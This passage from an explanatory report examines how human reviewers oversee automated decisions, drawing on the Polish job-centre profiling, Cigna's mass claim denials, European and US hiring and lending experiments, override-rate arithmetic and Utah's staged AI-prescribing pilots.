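When an organization discloses nothing, readers may still find it hard to tell whether it automates decisions. In October 2025, under separate rules on publishing information, the OAIC reviewed 23 government agencies with statutory authority to automate decisions. It found that 17 percent disclosed doing so and 9 percent probably automated decisions without disclosing it. For the other 74 percent, or about 17 agencies, it could not tell from public sources whether they used automation. The students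 in New York had the same difficulty with private employers.

Australia's new duty should make some omissions from privacy policies more informative. In New York, an investigator who learns that an employer bought ranking software still has to find out how much weight managers give it. In Australia, the investigator would only have to show that the ranking was a key factor, even if it was not the most important one. The ICO found British employers for its recruitment study partly through case studies on software suppliers' websites, and the OAIC could compare similar case studies with the privacy policies of the suppliers' customers. The OAIC has also begun to use stronger enforcement powers, announcing its first infringement and compliance notices on December 3, a week before the duty starts (OAIC, 2026).

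## What reviewers do in practice, and what replaces them

Most of these laws either reduce an organisation's duties if a person makes the decision or require it to appoint people to oversee the software. Both approaches protect applicants only if those people notice mistakes and act on them. Journalists and researchers have found that reviewers often do not, though some working conditions seem to help.

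### Too much trust and too little

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, automation bias (accepting a machine's output too readily) can lead people to act on bad advice and overlook problems that a system fails to flag. An underwriter acts on bad advice if she upholds a refusal because the applicant's score is 590, even though the credit report lists somebody else's debt.

People can also reject good advice, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion. They often accept advice that matches their own opinion and reject the rest. The same underwriter might uphold the system's refusals of immigrants without much thought and approve recent graduates despite a sound warning.

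To tell these mistakes from good judgment, researchers need to know the right answer and what the person would have decided alone. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares people at the US Military Academy with the general public, recorded participants' own answers before showing them the AI's. It counted a response as automation bias only when the participant dropped their own answer to follow wrong advice. The hypothetical lender could not identify automation bias this way from its records, because its underwriters see the refusal before they form an opinion.

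### Polish job centres and an American insurer

In the Polish system that sorted job seekers into three profiles, the clerk began with a computer-based interview. HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, explains that the questions seemed open-ended but had fixed answers, such as 22 for the main obstacle to returning to work. An algorithm turned the answers into a score and a profile, and the profile determined what help the person could apply for. It put 2 percent of unemployed people in profile I, 65 percent in profile II and 33 percent in profile III.

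Clerks could change the profile but did so in fewer than one in 100 cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. That figure alone does not prove that they deferred to the software, since they would also have made few changes if the profiles were nearly always right. Heavy workloads and managers who forbade changes make deference the more likely explanation. Appeals might have settled the question, but Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that the tool deprived people of a right of appeal.

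The evidence about the insurer Cigna is more direct, because it includes the time doctors spent. In 2023 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported from internal records that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 payment claims over two months of the previous year, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total, compared with 25,000 hours if each claim had taken five minutes. The company's system let doctors reject a claim on medical grounds without opening the patient's file, and one medical director denied about 60,000 claims in a month. A former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time", according to the Becker's article *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*.

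Cigna (2023) called the portrayal inaccurate. It said the software only matched the doctor's billing codes against the company's published coverage policies and did not use AI or an algorithm. Cigna also said that the review took place after treatment, so it did not deny anyone care, and that most patients paid nothing extra. It said the process helped pay physicians faster for common, relatively inexpensive tests and treatments.

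The timing matters because a refused payment does less harm than a refused operation, though ProPublica reported that refused payments left some people with unexpected bills. Whether the software counts as AI matters less, because software that compares codes can still produce the result that a doctor signs, and many of the laws in California, Colorado and Europe would treat it the same way as AI. The 1.2-second figure does not show how many denials were wrong. If the codes were reliable, most denials may have been right, but in that case the doctor's signature added nothing to them.

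Some reviewers do read the files. PNHP, a group of American physicians that campaigns for national health insurance, carries an account of a Cigna doctor named Day, who researched guidelines and studied patients' records before denying anything. She said that files prepared by the company's nurses increasingly contained errors that could have led to wrongful denials. Because she worked carefully, she cleared fewer cases than many of her peers, and a company that ranks its doctors by the number of cases they clear would rank her below them.

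### Recruiters and lenders under observation

Workplace records rarely include the right answer, so researchers run experiments in which they know it. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes one that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with professionals from the two fields where the AI Act's oversight duties will matter most.

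In February 2023, 528 people in Italy and Germany did two tasks. In the first, they added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. In the second, they received a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and chose how much to pay back. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score, and favoured men and Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

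That summer, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each looked at 12 pairs of these applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. About a third chose alone, a third saw grades from a fair model, and a third saw grades from a generic one. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

Participants did not defer to the software. Even when a model strongly preferred one applicant, they chose that person only about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. They would have done better to follow the advice, according to the full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025). Bankers who saw the generic model's grades chose borrowers who repaid 110 points on average, while the model's own choices repaid 120. Borrowers chosen by bankers without any model repaid 109, about the same as a random selection would have. The model's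 advantage may be exaggerated because the researchers did not test their models on a separate group of applicants.

The biased advice still influenced participants' choices. Those who used the generic models chose Italians less often than those without AI. The effect on gender is less clear. Participants without AI slightly favoured women, and the fair models removed that preference. According to the conference paper, the generic models turned it into a bias against women. In the full report's detailed analysis, this reversal appears mainly among male participants.

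These professionals rejected much of the good advice and still absorbed some of the prejudice. A regulator might have thought them independent if it had looked only at how often they disagreed with the strongest recommendations, which was about 45 percent of the time. They also followed the generic models as readily as the fair ones, even though the researchers had warned them that relying on a generic model might lead them to discriminate. So an organisation that tells its reviewers about a system's known bias, as several of these laws require, cannot assume that they will correct for it.

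In later interviews with 13 participants, the professionals said their job was to represent their employer's point of view, and they did not want to challenge its guidelines. They asked for clearer advice on when to override a recommendation and for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well, and written authority to override would not have given them either.

In a University of Washington experiment, which also happened to have 528 participants, people followed the AI much more often. Each participant chose three of five candidates to interview, in four rounds. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that the four qualified candidates had equal credentials, while their names and affiliations signalled their race. Participants first chose without AI, then with simulated recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. *Linguistic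 Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that they followed biased recommendations up to 90 percent of the time.

The two results are compatible. When the qualified candidates are equally good, a reviewer has no evidence to resist the advice, and following it seems harmless. The European participants, by contrast, had visible differences to weigh and money at stake. Real hiring includes both situations, but the Washington result is more worrying for a recruiter who has an hour to read 50 similar applications.

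### What helps reviewers

Researchers have tested several ways to improve review, but *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, describes the causes of automation bias and its remedies as scientifically uncertain.

**Effort.** The *International AI Safety Report* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if the correction took extra work or if they had a favourable opinion of AI. Overturning a refusal can take extra work at the lender too, because its underwriters need a second signature to approve a loan above $10,000 but not to uphold a refusal. Asking for written reasons only when somebody overrides the software would also add work to corrections. Colorado's August draft avoids this problem because the reviewer must justify the outcome either way.

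**Time.** *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) had pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments with advice, they changed their minds 67 times about whether the share was above 25 percent. They were right to change in 29 cases and wrong in 38, so by this measure the advice did slightly more harm than good. Under time pressure, the rate of wrongful changes stayed at about 7 percent, but the experts' estimates were less accurate. These cases are few, and the study describes them without a statistical test. Still, a company that gave its reviewers less time might see no change in how often they deferred to the software, even as their mistakes became more serious.

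**Explanations.** *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that explanations about fairness helped people make fairer decisions in simulated parole cases. It measured automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI, which is a rough measure because agreeing with a correct recommendation is not a mistake. The European professionals saw a grade for each characteristic of each applicant, but still chose no better than colleagues without AI. Everyone in their experiment who saw a recommendation also saw these grades, so it cannot show whether the professionals would have done worse without the grades.

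**Training.** At the University of Washington, bias fell by 13 percent when participants first took a test of unconscious associations. The test takes only a few minutes, but it left most of the bias in place. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training on cases where the system is known to be wrong. This seems more useful than a general warning, because an underwriter who has seen the score fail on short credit histories knows what to look for.

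**Expertise and stakes.** *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. In all four, experts did tasks from their own work. Other studies that did the same found automation bias, but with much weaker evidence. Five of the nine studies that found the bias used paid online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and often knew little about the task.

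This is the best evidence for professional reviewers, and it suggests that laboratory studies can exaggerate the problem. But Cigna's doctors were also experts doing their own work. Online workers hurry because they are paid by the task, and an employer can create the same incentive with a daily target.

### Green's case against oversight rules

The policy scholar Ben Green (2021) argues that policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms can make matters worse. He surveyed 41 such policies and found that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. As a result, he argues, the policies legitimise faulty or controversial systems, because an agency can answer criticism by pointing to its reviewers. When something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can also blame the employee who approved the decision.

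Green would replace this with institutional oversight in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show with empirical evidence that any human oversight it proposes would work. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the system only with democratic approval.

Under such a rule, Poland's labour ministry would have had to test whether clerks could spot a wrong profile before relying on them. A trial in a few job centres might have revealed the workloads and the managers' instructions. Canada's published assessments are a step in this direction, but departments do not have to prove that their officers catch mistakes, and the public does not vote on the system.

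Green's argument remains relevant because governments still rely on reviewers. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes the human in the loop as the default safeguard in American public-sector policy, including the White House's recent framework and new state bills.

Defenders of human review mostly accept that a lone reviewer at the end of the process is weak, and want better oversight instead of less. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025), in *Rethinking the Loop*, propose surrounding AI for public benefits with human oversight. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) treats oversight as a job that somebody has to design, and calls this an overlooked part of the problem. On that view, Cigna's 1.2 seconds are evidence that the company organised the work badly, and little evidence of what doctors can do.

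In most of these experiments, the reviewer has the same information as the software, or less, and can only weigh it differently. A refused applicant, however, may bring new information. The Colorado tenant in the department's example had proof that investigations had cleared them of fault, and a person could understand that proof without outperforming an algorithm. The experiments provide little evidence about how reviewers handle such information, so they weaken the case for routine approval of outputs more than the case for a right to be heard.

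Green's proposal also has limits. It concerns government, and there is no obvious public body to approve a private lender's credit score. An agency with a good justification could still run its reviews badly. His demand for evidence is easier to apply to private companies, since a bank could test its underwriters before listing them as a safeguard in its impact assessment.

### What an override rate leaves out

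Organisations that do produce evidence about reviewers usually start with the override rate, which is easy to count but is a poor measure of how many mistakes reviewers catch.

Suppose software refuses 1,000 applicants, 50 of them wrongly. A reviewer reads all 1,000 files and overturns ten refusals, eight of them rightly. The override rate is 1 percent. The reviewer has caught 16 percent of the wrongful refusals, left 42 in place and wrongly approved two people, so the number of mistakes falls from 50 to 44.

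Other reviewers could produce quite different results from the same files:

| | Override rate | Wrongful refusals caught | Wrongful refusals left | Wrongful approvals added | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 0% | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Careful reviewer who rarely intervenes | 1% | 8 | 42 | 2 | 44 |
| Reviewer who favours friends | 1% | 0 | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Reviewer who often intervenes | 10% | 40 | 10 | 60 | 70 |

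The careful reviewer and the one who favours friends have the same override rate, but the careful one reduces the number of mistakes and the other increases it. The reviewer who often intervenes catches 80 percent of the wrongful refusals but makes the most mistakes overall. Compared with having no reviewer, this person prevents 40 wrongful refusals but adds 60 wrongful approvals, which is worthwhile if a wrongful refusal does more than one and a half times as much harm as a wrongful approval.

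The careful reviewer is also better than the 16 percent suggests. Only one refusal in 20 is wrong, so somebody who overturned 20 at random would expect to be right about once. This reviewer overturned ten and was right eight times. But the reviewer also read and upheld 42 wrongful refusals, which an auditor who checked only the overrides would never see. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore advises organisations to examine reviewers' agreements with the software as well as their disagreements. A second person who reread 100 of the 990 upheld refusals, chosen at random, would expect to find about four wrong ones.

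Planted test cases are more direct. The organisation adds files with known answers to the reviewer's normal work, including some correct refusals so that it can also count wrongful approvals. The files have to look ordinary, because reviewers who recognise a test will read it more carefully than the rest. The organisation also needs many test files. If a reviewer catches three of 20 planted mistakes, the measured rate is 15 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 5 to 36 percent.

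Time per case can expose a sham review, since nobody can assess a patient's records in 1.2 seconds. It cannot prove that a review was good, because an underwriter may leave a file open for 15 minutes without reading it. Appeals reveal mistakes that the first reviewer missed, especially if the organisation records why each decision was reversed, but only in cases where people object. The Amsterdam judges who found Uber's reviews largely symbolic would have learned far more from these measures than from the company's assurance that two employees had agreed.

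### When nobody reads each case

Instead of reviewing each decision, some organisations test the software beforehand, limit what it may decide, check a sample of its decisions, and let people reach a human if something goes wrong. A pilot in Utah that began on October 5, 2026 uses all of these protections. It allows Nolla Health, a start-up, to have its AI issue first prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. An adult answers a questionnaire, scans their face, and gets a treatment plan within 10 to 15 minutes.

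The company had tested the system on more than 10,000 cases, its chief medical adviser told KSL (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*). The pilot covers only mild to moderate acne and drugs applied to the skin. If a patient needs anything else or does not improve, a clinician takes over. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes how the physicians' role shrinks as the pilot goes on.

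| Stage | What physicians review | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| Up to 500 patients | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| After that | A physician reviews 10 percent of prescriptions each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a clinician | – |

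To move to the next stage, the company needs 95 percent agreement between the AI and the physicians, no serious harm to any patient, and written approval from the state. This is much closer to Green's approach than permanent review is, because the company must produce evidence before it can reduce the human role. An ordinary deployer can dismiss its reviewers at any time, as long as it then follows the rules for automated decisions.

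One weakness of this evidence is that physicians who see the AI's prescription before forming their own opinion may agree with it too easily, which would help the company pass. The 95 percent figure would be more meaningful if physicians chose a treatment first and only then compared it with the AI's.

The figure also depends on how the company counts agreement, because two physicians review each of the first cases. If each agrees with the AI 95 percent of the time and their disagreements are unrelated, both will agree with it in about 90 percent of cases.

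A small group also provides little evidence about rare harm. If the treatment seriously harmed one patient in 500, the chance of seeing no such case would be 82 percent among the first 100 patients and 37 percent among the first 500. Accepting this uncertainty is sensible for acne creams, because serious reactions should be rare and patients can usually stop the treatment.

Sampling in the final stage, unlike approval in the first, is meant to help the company detect problems and correct the software. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month and 20 are wrong. A physician who reads 100 of them will find about two of the mistakes, if the physician recognises them, and there is roughly a 12 percent chance that the sample contains none. The other 18 or so patients have to rely on the weekly check-ins or on messaging a physician, which they can do at any time at no extra charge.

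The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts 12 months, relaxes only specified rules and is expressly not an endorsement of the product. A patient who suffers physical harm can still sue under laws that the agreement does not waive. The company reports monthly to the state on how many patients it has served and how they have fared.

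An earlier Utah pilot led to a dispute over who gets to judge the safeguards. In that pilot, a company called Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions for 191 common drugs (Fierce Healthcare, *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*). Physicians were to check the first 250 patients' renewals live and the next 1,000 afterwards. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, considered these safeguards meaningful (Stanford FSI, *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*). But the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in a letter that it had learned of the agreement only after the fact. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, the state noted in its reply the next day (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). For the acne pilot, the state included board members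 from the development stage, its AI office told KSL.

The lender could copy parts of this by having two underwriters decide 100 applications without seeing the score, then comparing their decisions with the program's. It would let the program refuse applicants without human review only if the decisions were close enough. It could also keep applicants with short credit histories out of the automated process, much as Nolla sends patients who need other drugs to a clinician.

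The lender would have more trouble copying the later stages. An acne patient can see when a cream is not working and report it at a weekly check-in. A borrower whom the program wrongly refuses cannot tell that refusal from a correct one. If the lender stopped reading refusals and waited for complaints, it could miss errors for years, so it would need a larger sample than Nolla's.
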